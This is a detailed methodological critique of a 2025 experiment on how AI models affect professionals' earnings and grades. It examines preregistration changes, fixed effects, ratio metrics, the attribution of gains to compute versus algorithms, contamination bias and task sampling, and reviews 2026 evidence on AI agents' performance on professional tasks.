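Economists often register an experiment before running it so that readers can check whether the researcher chose the analysis after seeing the data. Merali describes this experiment as preregistered, but the registration number in the paper is for *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali, 2024), the registration for the translation experiment. A separate registration from May 2025 corresponds to the 2025 experiment, but it describes a rather different study.

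| | Registration, May 2025 | Paper, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professions | Managers, consultants, data analysts, solicitors, software engineers | Managers, consultants, data analysts |
| AI models | 16 | 13 |
| Participants | 250 | More than 500 |
| Tasks per person | A baseline task and three others | One |
| Main explanatory variable | Logarithm of training compute | Release date in the headline result, then compute |

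Changes like these are common when recruitment proves difficult or new models come out, and the larger number of participants is an improvement. The change in the main variable matters more. Merali registered the effect of compute as the main test, but that effect isn't significant in the paper. The headline figure of 8 percent a year is based on release dates. Neither release dates nor the split between agentic and non-agentic tasks appears in the public registration. The second main registered test was whether larger models help people of high and low ability differently, but it isn't in any of the paper's 30 regression tables.

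The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Merali had planned the release-date regression or the agentic split. If these analyses weren't planned, results with p-values around 0.04 or 0.05 deserve more scepticism, because a researcher who tries several analyses will sometimes get such a result by chance. The overall gains in earnings and grades have very small p-values, so they are much less likely to be explained this way.

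### Agentic work since the experiment

Participants used text-only chatbots with little access to other tools. Merali warns that this setup may understate what AI could already do, particularly on agentic tasks. By the end of 2026, it was well out of date.

AI systems now often act instead of only answering. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,000 tools that connect AI agents to other software, and found that tools that change something, rather than only look things up, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads between January 2025 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads, so this is weak evidence about consultants or managers. Office work may be shifting in a similar way, though. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's legal, finance and recruiting staff had switched to its Codex agent as their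 main AI tool by around April 2026. OpenAI's employees are unusually keen on its products, so they may not be typical of office workers.

Agents have also become much better at professional tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a test of 480 long tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which require agents to work across several applications. In January, the best model completed 22.7 percent of the consulting tasks on its first attempt, and the best scores in the other two professions were below 28 percent. Later in the year, a model on the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scored 75.5 percent across the three professions. Mercor had revised the test since January, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of such a large rise. The best score on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a separate test of financial analysts'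 work, was 69 percent in November 2026.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compares AI models directly with people on accounting tasks. Barton hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from another Mercor test. They scored about 37 percent on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts at four tasks, and each attempt took less than 10 minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant.

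These results make it unlikely that the small gains on Merali's agentic tasks still reflect what AI can do. They can't replace the estimate of $0.18 a minute, because they compare AI with a marking scheme or with people working alone. Updating that estimate would require comparing people doing the same task with and without an agent. Merali's results on quality are a reason not to assume that a better agent will improve its user's work.

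The newer evidence also suggests that "agentic" is too broad a category. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems but only 25 percent for writing code to run finished models for users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Both tasks involve several steps with outside tools, so a single coefficient for agentic tasks would average over very different effects.

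Longer tasks are still harder, although success rates have risen quickly:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. If they stopped giving agents the tasks that usually failed, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't changed. Cell intercepts address this problem of a changing task mix, but length bands correct for only part of it.

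People also remain involved in much of the successful work. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

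## What the fixed effects identify in that experiment

Merali's appendix includes enough regression output to show what effect the nine cell intercepts had and which headline numbers depend on them. The registry entry lists no public data, so the recalculated figures below come only from published coefficients, standard errors and sample sizes. The raw data could change some of these figures, mainly those that depend on the spread of task times.

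### The effect of having AI

Merali ran each regression with and without an intercept for each cell. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Effect of access to AI | No cell intercepts | Cell intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.492 (0.171) | $0.558 (0.164) |
| Total earnings per minute | $0.955 (0.307) | $1.060 (0.300) |
| Grade out of 7 | 0.561 (0.169) | 0.595 (0.170) |
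| Seconds taken | −101 (125) | −143 (116) |

With cell intercepts, the effects on earnings and grades are about three and a half standard errors above zero. Because Merali assigned AI at random, we can conclude that access to it raised average earnings per minute and grades among people doing the same task in the same profession. The problems described below don't affect that conclusion, but they do affect how large the gain looks and what we can infer about its cause.

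The intercepts raised the estimates slightly because AI users happened to get slower tasks. Of the 316 AI users with a grade above zero, 149 (47 percent) had an agentic task, compared with 62 of the 161 people without AI (39 percent). A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 14. Because of this imbalance, the raw comparison understates the time saved by about 42 seconds.

The intercepts improved precision only slightly, reducing the standard error for base earnings from 0.171 to 0.164, because the cells explain only about a tenth of the variation in earnings per minute. In the translation experiment, language and text explained nearly half the variation in grades.

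Cell intercepts also can't correct for who is missing from the data. The earnings regressions exclude submissions graded below 2, and AI could affect who gets such a grade. When a regression has only one dummy, we can work out the group sizes from the ratio of its two standard errors. Here they are 292 people with AI and 145 without, so about 8 percent of the AI users and 10 percent of the others were excluded for a grade of 1. If we count their earnings as zero, the averages become $1.36 a minute with AI and $0.88 without. The gap is then $0.48, compared with $0.49 originally, so the exclusion isn't a serious problem.

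### The baseline behind the 81 percent

The reported gain of 81 percent in base earnings is $0.558 divided by $0.686. Merali describes the $0.686 as the control group's average, but it is the constant from the regression with cell intercepts, which describes only the omitted cell. The control group's actual average is the constant from the regression without cell intercepts, $0.982. Dividing by that gives

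$$\frac{0.558}{0.982}=57\text{ percent}$$

The control group's mix of tasks differed a little from everyone else's, so we can also estimate what the whole sample would have earned without AI. Average earnings across all 437 people were $1.311 a minute, and 66.8 percent of them had AI. The baseline is therefore

$$1.311-0.668\times0.558=0.938$$

and the gain is 59 percent. This baseline is the constant that Stata's fixed-effects command would have reported, because that command, as Gould explains, makes the cell effects average zero across the sample.

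| Outcome | Gain | Reported percentage | Relative to the control average | Relative to the whole-sample baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.558 | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Total earnings per minute | $1.060 | 146% | 79% | 83% |
| Grade | 0.595 | 18% | 16% | 17% |

The 146 percent is the least reliable figure. Its denominator, $0.727, has a standard error of $0.506, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −$0.26 to $1.72. Dividing by a number that could plausibly be zero can produce almost any percentage. If the software had omitted a better-paid cell, the same data would have given a much smaller percentage.

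The raw data would show the control average in each cell, and therefore whether AI raises earnings by a similar percentage across cells. Even with those data, the 81 percent would still not describe the whole sample.

### The "agentic task" coefficient

Merali's test of whether AI helps less with agentic tasks also includes a coefficient for the agentic label on its own. Without AI, agentic tasks take an estimated 456 seconds longer than non-agentic ones (standard error 203), and their grades are an estimated 0.47 points higher (standard error 0.29).

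The cell intercepts already absorb the agentic label, so the software can report a coefficient for it only by dropping one of the cell dummies. The 7.6-minute coefficient therefore doesn't show that agentic tasks take that much longer.

We can confirm this from the adjusted R-squared, which penalises a regression for each explanatory variable:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of explanatory variables, not counting the constant. The regression for time taken with cell intercepts but no agentic label has an $n$ of 437, an $R^2$ of 0.1628 and an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.1451. Solving for $k$ gives 9.03, so the regression had nine explanatory variables: AI access and eight dummies for the nine cells.

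In the version with the label and its product with AI, the two figures are 0.163 and 0.143. Allowing for rounding, the only whole-number count that fits is ten. Merali added two variables but the count rose by only one, so the label must have replaced a cell dummy. The 7.6 minutes is therefore the estimated gap between one agentic cell and one non-agentic cell, and dropping a different dummy would have changed it. With the raw data, a researcher could compare the average control time in the four agentic cells with the average in the other five.

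The coefficient on the product doesn't have this problem. For base earnings, it is −$0.654 a minute whichever dummy the software drops. This is AI's effect on agentic tasks ($0.178 a minute) minus its effect on non-agentic tasks ($0.832 a minute).

These two effects should average to the pooled effect if we apply the regression's weights, which are group size times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share with AI. Treating each type of task as a single cell, the weights are

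$$266\times0.628\times0.372=62.1,\qquad 211\times0.706\times0.294=43.8$$

Non-agentic tasks get 59 percent of the weight, so the weighted average is $0.56, which matches the pooled estimate. The formula uses the slightly larger sample that includes grades of 1, but that makes little difference.

The estimated difference between the two types of task is therefore valid, but it depends on which outcome is used. There is almost no evidence of a difference in time taken. AI saved 171 seconds on non-agentic tasks and 105 on agentic ones, a difference of 67 seconds with a standard error of 236. The evidence that AI helped less with agentic work comes mostly from earnings per minute, which give far more weight to people who finish very quickly.

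### Minutes saved and earnings per minute

Because everyone who passed received the same $15 base payment, Merali calls base earnings per minute "functionally the inverse of time taken". This inverse relationship holds for each person but not for averages. The control group took 26.7 minutes on average and the AI users took 25.0, or 6 percent less. With cell intercepts, the saving is 9 percent of the control average. Neither saving is statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the second runs from a 23 percent saving to a 5 percent increase in time.

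If everybody had worked 9 percent faster, earnings per minute would have risen by 10 percent. Instead, they rose by 57 percent.

For example, suppose one worker needs 10 minutes and another needs 40 for a task that pays $15. They earn $1.50 and $0.375 a minute, an average of $0.94. Now suppose AI saves one of them 5 minutes.

| | Times (minutes) | Average time | Average earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
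| Without AI | 10 and 40 | 25 | $0.94 |
| The fast worker saves 5 minutes | 5 and 40 | 22.5 (−10%) | $1.69 (+80%) |
| The slow worker saves 5 minutes | 10 and 35 | 22.5 (−10%) | $0.96 (+3%) |

The total time saved is the same in both cases, but average earnings rise by 80 percent in one and 3 percent in the other. Average earnings could rise even if the work took longer overall. If the fast worker finishes in 5 minutes and the slow one now needs 50, average time rises by 10 percent and average earnings per minute rise by 76 percent.

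The alternative is to divide total pay by total minutes. As *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) points out, a ratio of totals is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by their denominators. Here the denominator is minutes, so someone who takes 40 minutes counts four times as much as someone who takes 10.

On this measure, the control group earned $15 per 26.7 minutes, or $0.56 a minute, and the AI users earned $0.60. AI therefore added 4 cents a minute, compared with 49 cents when we average each person's earnings per minute. Both figures come from the same 437 people, before we add cell intercepts.

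Companies that test websites often have to choose between these two methods. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, report that the methods sometimes gave opposite results in experiments at eBay. In their simplified example, a new design lowers the ratio of totals from 0.64 to 0.54 but raises the average of the individual ratios from 0.50 to 0.67. They recommend treating such a conflict as a warning that the groups contain different mixes of people, or that the effect varies between people, and then analysing each type of user separately.

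Cell intercepts do something similar by comparing people within the same cell, but they don't resolve the conflict in this experiment. The remaining explanation is that times vary a lot within cells, and more so among the AI users. The omitted cell suggests how much this matters. Its predicted time without AI is 23.4 minutes, below the control average, yet its predicted earnings per minute are also lower. Other cells probably had more people who finished extremely quickly.

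The published averages could result from very different distributions of gains among AI users. If a tenth of them pasted in the model's answer and finished in two and a quarter minutes, while the other nine tenths took as long as they would have without AI, average time would fall by 2.4 minutes and average earnings would rise by $0.57 a minute. Both figures are close to the estimates with cell intercepts.

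But the gains could also have been widespread. Task times often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The median time is then

$$\text{median}=\sqrt{\frac{15\times\text{average time}}{\text{average earnings per minute}}}$$

The averages without cell intercepts imply 20.2 minutes without AI and 15.9 with it, so the typical worker would save 21 percent. The raw data would immediately show which account is more accurate.

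Which average is more useful depends on the question. A firm that has a fixed set of reports to write and gives one to each employee cares about total minutes. If everyone instead worked the same number of hours, each at their own steady pace, average earnings per minute would measure output per hour, since fast workers would finish more tasks. But each participant did only one task, so nobody can tell whether the quick ones were consistently quick, found that task easy or put in less effort.

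METR's trial with experienced software developers avoided the problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) defines the effect as average time with AI divided by average time without it, minus one, and estimates it using the logarithm of time. Logarithms limit the influence of very fast and very slow people. In the example above, the average log time falls by the equivalent of 29 percent when the fast worker saves 5 minutes and by 6 percent when the slow worker does.

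Merali's registration lists log time as the first primary outcome, followed by earnings per hour and the grade. The paper relates log time to release dates and to compute, but does not regress it on access to AI. That regression would be the most useful addition to the tables.

Another check would be to limit the influence of extreme values. Researchers often do this by winsorizing, or replacing any value beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that they tend to choose the cutoffs ad hoc, and develops more systematic methods for outcomes with many extreme values. One of these methods gives an estimate that can be read as a weighted average of the treatment's effects at different points in the distribution. If the earnings gain were much smaller under such a method, that would suggest the gain came mainly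 from a few very fast finishers.

### Whether newer models helped more

The estimate of 8 percent a year comes from a regression that assigns people without AI a release date of zero months, so its slope mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. We can estimate how much this mixing affects the result.

Suppose every model changes the outcome by the same amount $\delta$, so that newer ones are no better. The slope would then be the covariance between having AI and the release month, divided by the variance of the release month, times $\delta$:

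$$b=\delta\,\frac{(1-p)\,m}{s^2+(1-p)\,m^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of people with AI, and $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the release month among AI users. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, which is month 8, and GPT-5 in August 2025, month 33. If the 13 models were evenly spaced between those dates, $m$ would be 20.5 and $s^2$ about 61. With 66 percent of the sample using AI, $b$ is about $0.034\,\delta$.

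The table compares the slopes this formula predicts with the ones Merali reports. For grades, it uses only the non-agentic tasks and the share of people who had AI on those tasks.

| Outcome | Gain from having AI | Monthly slope if all models were equally good | Reported monthly slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute, without bonuses | $0.558 | $0.0191 | $0.0194 |
| Total earnings per minute | $1.060 | $0.0362 | $0.0365 |
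| Grade, non-agentic tasks | 0.824 | 0.0289 | 0.0320 |

Merali reports that a year of progress in AI models raises the value of an hour's work by about $14, or $26 with bonuses. But the regressions would give almost the same figures even if a model from 2025 were no more useful than one from 2023.

The prediction assumes evenly spaced release dates, and the samples differ slightly, so the close match is partly luck. If the release dates were more spread out or closer together, the first predicted slope would range from about $0.016 to $0.021, which would still account for most of the reported slope.

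We can't make the same comparison for task time because the effect of AI on log time isn't published. An 18 percent saving from every model would be enough to produce the whole 8 percent a year. That saving is larger than the 9 percent fall in average time but smaller than the 21 percent saving under the lognormal assumption.

The difference in progress between task types has the same weakness. Base earnings rise by $0.028 a month on non-agentic tasks and $0.007 on agentic ones, which Merali interprets as slower progress on agentic work. The slopes would be about $0.029 and $0.006 even if all models were equally good, because having any AI helped more with non-agentic tasks.

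The grades give another reason for doubt. On non-agentic tasks, they rise by 0.38 points per year of model release date when the regression includes people without AI. But among AI users alone, grades didn't rise with training compute. Newer models were generally trained with more compute, so if they had really improved grades by that much, grades should have risen at least somewhat with compute.

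Newer models may still have helped people more. The obvious test is to compare only the AI users. But judging by how much log times vary, the estimated annual change would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A true trend of 8 percent a year would be barely more than one standard error from zero, so the experiment was probably too small to detect it.

### Compute and algorithms

In the abstract, Merali attributes 56 percent of the gains to compute and 44 percent to algorithmic progress. The algorithmic share is what remains of the annual fall in log time after subtracting the part attributed to compute.

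This remainder also contains any benefit of having AI at all, because only the calendar slope (the one for release dates) is estimated from data that include people without AI. If newer models were no better than older ones and compute made no difference, the subtraction could still show algorithmic progress of 8 percent a year, even though the true remainder would be zero.

The compute regression also doesn't hold algorithms fixed. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, with better training methods and data, so the compute slope includes some of the benefit of those improvements.

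An extreme case makes this clear. Suppose compute has no effect on task time and better algorithms alone reduce log time by 0.048 a year. Suppose also that training compute grows 6.2-fold every year, in lockstep with release dates. Each year then adds $\log_{10}(6.2)=0.79$ tenfold steps of compute, and the regression would estimate the effect of one such step as

$$\frac{-0.048}{0.79}=-0.061$$

This is the slope that Merali found. In this imaginary world, subtracting the supposed compute effect from the true annual trend would attribute no progress to algorithms, even though they caused all of it. The first problem makes algorithmic progress look larger and the second makes it look smaller, so we can't tell in which direction the split is wrong.

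The split is also extremely unstable. The same subtraction gives these shares for different regressions in the appendix, which control for participants' backgrounds, abilities and familiarity with AI.

| Tasks | Annual fall in log time | Part attributed to compute | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.085 | 0.048 | 56% |
| Non-agentic | 0.114 | 0.044 | 38% |
| Non-agentic, with controls | 0.110 | 0.008 | 7% |
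| Agentic | 0.049 | 0.053 | 109% |
| Agentic, with controls | 0.101 | 0.058 | 57% |

Without controls, the estimates for agentic tasks imply that algorithms made people slower. For consultants, the compute slope has the opposite sign, so larger models are associated with longer task times. None of these compute slopes is statistically significant, and the differences between them are probably noise.

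The paper contains two versions of the split. In the table, the calendar slope is −0.0071 a month with only the cell intercepts, which gives 56 percent for compute, and −0.0069 with the full controls, which gives 58 percent. Merali probably used the first slope for the abstract and the second for the discussion.

A better regression would include both release date and compute, using only AI users. Merali says the paper combines the two variables, but none of the 30 regression tables shows the result. Such a regression would at least compare models of similar size from different dates, though its estimates would be imprecise because the two variables are correlated and there are only 13 models.

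The estimate could also still be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are. If they use more compute on designs they already know to be promising, some of the benefit of those designs will look like an effect of compute. Randomly assigning models to participants doesn't remove this bias, because nobody randomly assigned compute to the models.

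Researchers who study the models themselves have the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first compares models of different sizes within the same family, such as Llama 2, because they share the same algorithms and data. This shows how much compute alone improves benchmark results, so any further improvement over time can be attributed to algorithms. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates for the three families with enough data range from no reduction to a 50-fold one.

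There may be no single correct way to split the gains between algorithmic innovation and compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefits depend on the amount of compute. These are the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If an innovation helps large models much more than small ones, part of the gain requires both the innovation and the compute, so assigning that part to either one is arbitrary.

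An experiment could still measure the effect of compute more cleanly by randomly assigning people either a small or a large model from the same family. Differences in task times would then reflect model size, because the training method would be the same. The experiment would need many more than 316 AI users, since Merali's estimate for compute was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

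## Several AI models, few tasks and repeated workers

To learn whether GPT-5 helps people more than Llama 2 does, a researcher needs a separate estimate for each model. The obvious approach is to keep the cell intercepts and replace the single AI dummy with one dummy per model:

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+\sum_m \beta_m D_{im}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $D_{im}$ is 1 if person $i$ had model $m$ and 0 otherwise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues prove that if the models' effects differ between cells, the coefficient $\beta_m$ on one model can pick up the effects of the others, even with random assignment inside every cell. They call this contamination bias. Because of it, $\beta_m$ often isn't the effect of model $m$ compared with no AI.

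Write $\tau_k(c)$ for the effect of model $k$ in cell $c$. The coefficient on model $k$ is then

$$\beta_k=\sum_c w_{kk}(c)\,\tau_k(c)+\sum_{\ell\ne k}\sum_c w_{k\ell}(c)\,\tau_\ell(c)$$

The weights $w_{kk}(c)$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the first part is an average of model $k$'s own effects. A regression with a single treatment has only this part. For each other model, the weights add up to zero across cells, so some must be negative unless they are all zero. The terms for model $\ell$ cancel if its effect is the same in every cell, but usually don't if its effect varies.

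### How one model's effect ends up in another's coefficient

The following example takes its assignment shares from an example about school classes by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues. Each of its two tasks has 100 people, and times don't vary for any other reason.

| Task | People with model A | People with model B | People without AI | True effect of A | True effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
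| Memo | 5 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | −10 minutes |

Model A does nothing on either task. Yet the regression estimates that it slows people down by 4.7 minutes.

This happens because nobody has both models. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient on A depends on how far each person's access to A differs from what a regression would predict from their task and their access to B. People with B never have A, so the correct prediction for them is zero on both tasks. But the regression uses the same number on both tasks for how much having B lowers the chance of having A, so it predicts a chance of −20 percent for B users on the memo and +20 percent for B users on the plan.

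The 45 people who used B on the plan therefore enter the calculation of A's effect with a residual of −0.2, and they each saved 10 minutes:

$$\hat\beta_A=\frac{45\times(-0.2)\times(-10)}{19.3}=4.7$$

The 19.3 is the sum of everyone's squared residuals. The tasks' baseline times cancel because the residuals add up to zero within each task.

Merali's published estimates don't have this problem, because Merali puts all 13 models into one AI dummy, and the regressions on release date and on compute also have only one treatment variable. The drawback of pooling is that the estimate averages over strong and weak models, so it depends on the mix used in the experiment.

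The bias also disappears if each model has the same share of people in every cell. If the shares differ only by chance, the contamination averages out over many repetitions of the experiment. In a single experiment with about 24 users per model, however, it could distort a comparison between two models.

### Contamination in nine studies

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for contamination in nine published studies, of which six were experiments and three were observational studies of differences between racial groups. They found no evidence of bias in the experiments but meaningful bias in two of the observational studies. Those two studies also had the largest differences in group shares between cells.

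They examined one experiment in detail. Project STAR randomly placed Tennessee pupils in small classes, regular classes or regular classes with a teaching aide, and the shares varied by school. Among 5,868 kindergarten pupils, small classes raised test scores by an estimated 5.4 percentile points. The effects varied widely between schools, with a standard deviation of 11 points for small classes and 9 for aides. This alone doesn't produce much contamination, because the bias from another treatment is

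$$\text{correlation of weights and effects}\times\text{SD of weights}\times\text{SD of effects}$$

where SD means standard deviation. For the small-class coefficient this is roughly $0.10\times0.14\times9.1=0.13$ points, close to the 0.16 that the researchers calculated directly. Had the school effects lined up with the weights as closely as possible, the bias could have been about ten times larger. Experiments are therefore not immune, but the risk is small if the assignment shares are similar across cells.

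### Remedies for contamination

The most direct remedy is to interact every model with every cell, then average each model's effects across cells, weighted by cell size. In the example with two tasks, this correctly gives no effect for A and an average saving of 5 minutes for B. However, this requires every model to have users in every cell. Merali's experiment had 117 combinations of model and task, but its compute regressions included only 316 AI users. If these users had been assigned to combinations purely at random, about eight combinations would have been empty.

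A researcher can instead compare one model at a time with the control group and leave out everyone who used another model. The other models then can't affect the result, but the cells get different weights for different models. Suppose A were as good as B, saving 10 minutes on the plan and nothing on the memo. This method would estimate a saving of 6.4 minutes for A and 2.6 for B, because the plan gets 64 percent of the weight for A and 26 percent for B.

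To compare models, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose weighting the observations so that a given cell has the same weight for every model. A cell in which even one model is rare then gets little weight. With 13 models, the estimate could end up mostly describing a few tasks. Their R and Stata package, multe, measures the contamination and implements these remedies.

It is better to prevent the problem by assigning each model to the same share of people within every cell. With 13 models, a control group and nine tasks, putting one person in each combination would take 126 people. An experimenter who wants to rank individual models would do better to test three or four.

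### Tasks as a sample

Even a balanced experiment covers only the tasks the researcher chose. The standard errors in a regression with cell intercepts describe how much the estimate would vary if new workers did the same tasks. They don't include the variation from choosing other tasks, on which AI might help more or less.

A memory researcher who asks people to learn a list of words usually wants to draw conclusions about other words as well as other people. Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that studies of language often ignored variation between words. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) repeats the warning for psychology in general. Researchers who treat only the participants as a random sample will declare too many effects statistically significant, and Judd and his co-authors suspect that this explains many failed replications. Their earlier article,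 *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), proposes modelling variation between participants and variation between stimuli together.

For an AI experiment, this means letting the effect of AI vary between tasks:

$$y_i=\alpha_{c(i)}+(\beta+u_{c(i)})\,D_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the average effect over all the tasks that the researcher might have chosen, and $u_c$ is how far the effect on one task differs from it. The intercepts don't absorb $u_c$. If it has standard deviation $s$ and the experiment has $J$ tasks with equal weight, the standard error becomes

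$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{s^2}{J}}$$

where SE is the usual standard error. Recruiting more workers shrinks SE, but the error from the choice of tasks stays at $s/\sqrt J$ however many people take part.

### The gap between agentic and non-agentic tasks

This matters most for Merali's comparison of five non-agentic tasks with four agentic ones. AI's effect on base earnings per minute was $0.65 smaller on the agentic tasks, with a standard error of $0.33. No published table gives the gain for each task, so we have to assume a value for $s$. If it is $0.40, about half the estimated gain on non-agentic tasks, the standard error of the gap becomes

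$$\sqrt{0.332^2+\frac{0.4^2}{5}+\frac{0.4^2}{4}}=0.43$$

The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from −$1.49 to +$0.18, and the p-value rises from 0.05 to about 0.13. Other assumptions give these standard errors:

| Assumed $s$ | With the actual sample | With unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.33 | $0 |
| $0.20 | $0.36 | $0.13 |
| $0.40 | $0.43 | $0.27 |
| $0.80 | $0.63 | $0.54 |

The published result was barely significant, so even a modest $s$ is enough to make it insignificant. The four agentic tasks are also too similar to count as separate draws, since three of them rely on IMF documents. If AI had the same effect on those three, the four tasks would provide as much information about agentic work as 1.6 independent tasks.

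The estimate of the overall gain from AI is much more robust. With $s$ at $0.40 and nine tasks, the standard error of the $0.56 gain in base earnings rises from $0.16 to $0.21, so the estimate is still 2.6 standard errors above zero.

A reasonable objection is that Merali didn't draw the nine tasks at random. They were designed to be representative, but they all had to be short and suitable for grading, and the formula can't account for whole kinds of work that this leaves out, such as projects that take several days. A reader who only wants to know what AI did on these nine tasks can also use the published standard errors as they are. But Merali draws conclusions about agentic work in general, and the larger standard error is more appropriate for that.

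### More tasks with fewer workers on each

Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend using several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. With a fixed number of workers, this means using more tasks and assigning fewer workers to each.

If the same 437 people were spread over 45 tasks instead of nine, the standard error of the overall gain would fall from $0.21 to about $0.18, again taking $s$ as $0.40. Doubling the number of workers on the original nine tasks would reduce it by about the same amount. The extra tasks could well cost less than screening and paying 437 more professionals.

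The drawback is that each task would have only about ten people, too few to usefully estimate AI's effect on that task alone. Estimating the 36 additional intercepts also uses up some information, which the $0.18 takes into account. The experimenter would have to assign AI separately within each task, so that every task has people with and without it. Somebody also has to write the tasks and make sure that the graders apply the same standards to all of them.

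### When to cluster by worker

Experimenters often save money by giving each worker several tasks. A good translator tends to get high grades on all of them, so five translations by one person contain less information than five by different people. Standard errors clustered by worker account for this by allowing the errors for the same person to be correlated.

Whether clustering matters depends mainly on how the experimenter assigns AI. If people keep the same AI access for all their tasks, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about

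$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's errors on different tasks. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.25, the correct standard error is 1.4 times the ordinary one. If the experimenter draws AI access afresh for each task, a skilled worker raises the results with AI and without it about equally, and the ordinary standard error is roughly right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues follow this logic in Project STAR. They don't cluster their standard errors, because the experiment assigned pupils individually.

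Merali's 2025 paper doesn't mention clustering. Several of its tables use robust standard errors, which allow for unequal variances but still treat the observations as unrelated. The main earnings regression appears to use the simplest kind of standard error, which assumes equal variances too. We can check this because a regression with one explanatory variable and simple standard errors must satisfy

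$$R^2=\frac{t^2}{t^2+n-2}$$

where $t$ is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Without cell intercepts, the effect on base earnings is $0.492 with a standard error of $0.171, and $n$ is 437. The formula gives 0.0187, exactly the $R^2$ in the paper.

These standard errors are fine if each person did only one task, but the sources differ on whether they did. The paper says that participants completed one of three tasks for their profession. Merali's summary on the online forum LessWrong says that each participant completed "a subset of nine tasks", which could mean more than one. Merali's registration from May 2025 planned three tasks each after a baseline task. The paper's account fits the sample sizes best. More than 500 people took part and the largest regressions have 479 observations, but three tasks each would have produced about 1,500. Unless some participants did several tasks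 and many others dropped out, clustering by participant would change little.

It could matter more for the translation experiment, in which each person translated five texts. Merali's registration for that experiment describes splitting people among the 14 groups "in each follow-up task", which suggests that they were randomly assigned again for every text. But it also gives the individual as the unit of randomisation, so each person may have been assigned only once. If translators kept the same model throughout and the errors for each translator's texts had a correlation of 0.25, the standard error of AI's effect on grades would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. The estimated gain of 0.24 points would then no longer be statistically significant.

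### Worker fixed effects

Clustering corrects the standard error without making the estimate any more precise. Worker fixed effects can do that, by giving each person an intercept in addition to the cell intercepts:

$$y_{ij}=\alpha_{c(i,j)}+\eta_i+\beta D_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $j$ indexes the tasks that person $i$ does, and $\eta_i$ is the person's intercept. This works only if people do some tasks with AI and others without.

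Suppose workers' average times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and each worker's own times also have a standard deviation of 5 minutes from task to task. AI saves everyone the same amount of time. An experimenter can pay for 200 completed tasks, half of them with AI.

| Design | Workers | Standard error of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| One task per worker | 200 | 1.0 minutes |
| Two tasks per worker, both with AI or both without | 100 | 1.2 minutes |
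| Two tasks per worker, one with AI and one without, with worker intercepts | 100 | 0.7 minutes |

Getting from 1.0 to 0.7 with one task per worker would require twice as many completed tasks. The gain is smaller if AI helps some workers more than others. Judd and colleagues point out that when the same people work under both conditions, differences in their average performance drop out of the comparison, but differences in how they respond to the treatment remain.

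Worker fixed effects can't be used with one task per person, because each worker's intercept would fit that worker's only observation perfectly. This rules them out for the 2025 experiment if the paper's description is right. The registered version would have given each person three tasks and drawn the AI model again for each one, so Merali could have compared models used by the same worker.

The main risk is that one task affects the next. Someone who writes a memo with AI may copy its structure in the next memo without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is. People also get faster with practice, or get tired. Randomising the order of the conditions keeps practice and fatigue from favouring AI or the control condition on average, but it can't remove what people learned from the AI. Putting different kinds of task next to each other, or leaving some days between them, would reduce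 the problem, but the experiment would take longer and some participants would drop out.

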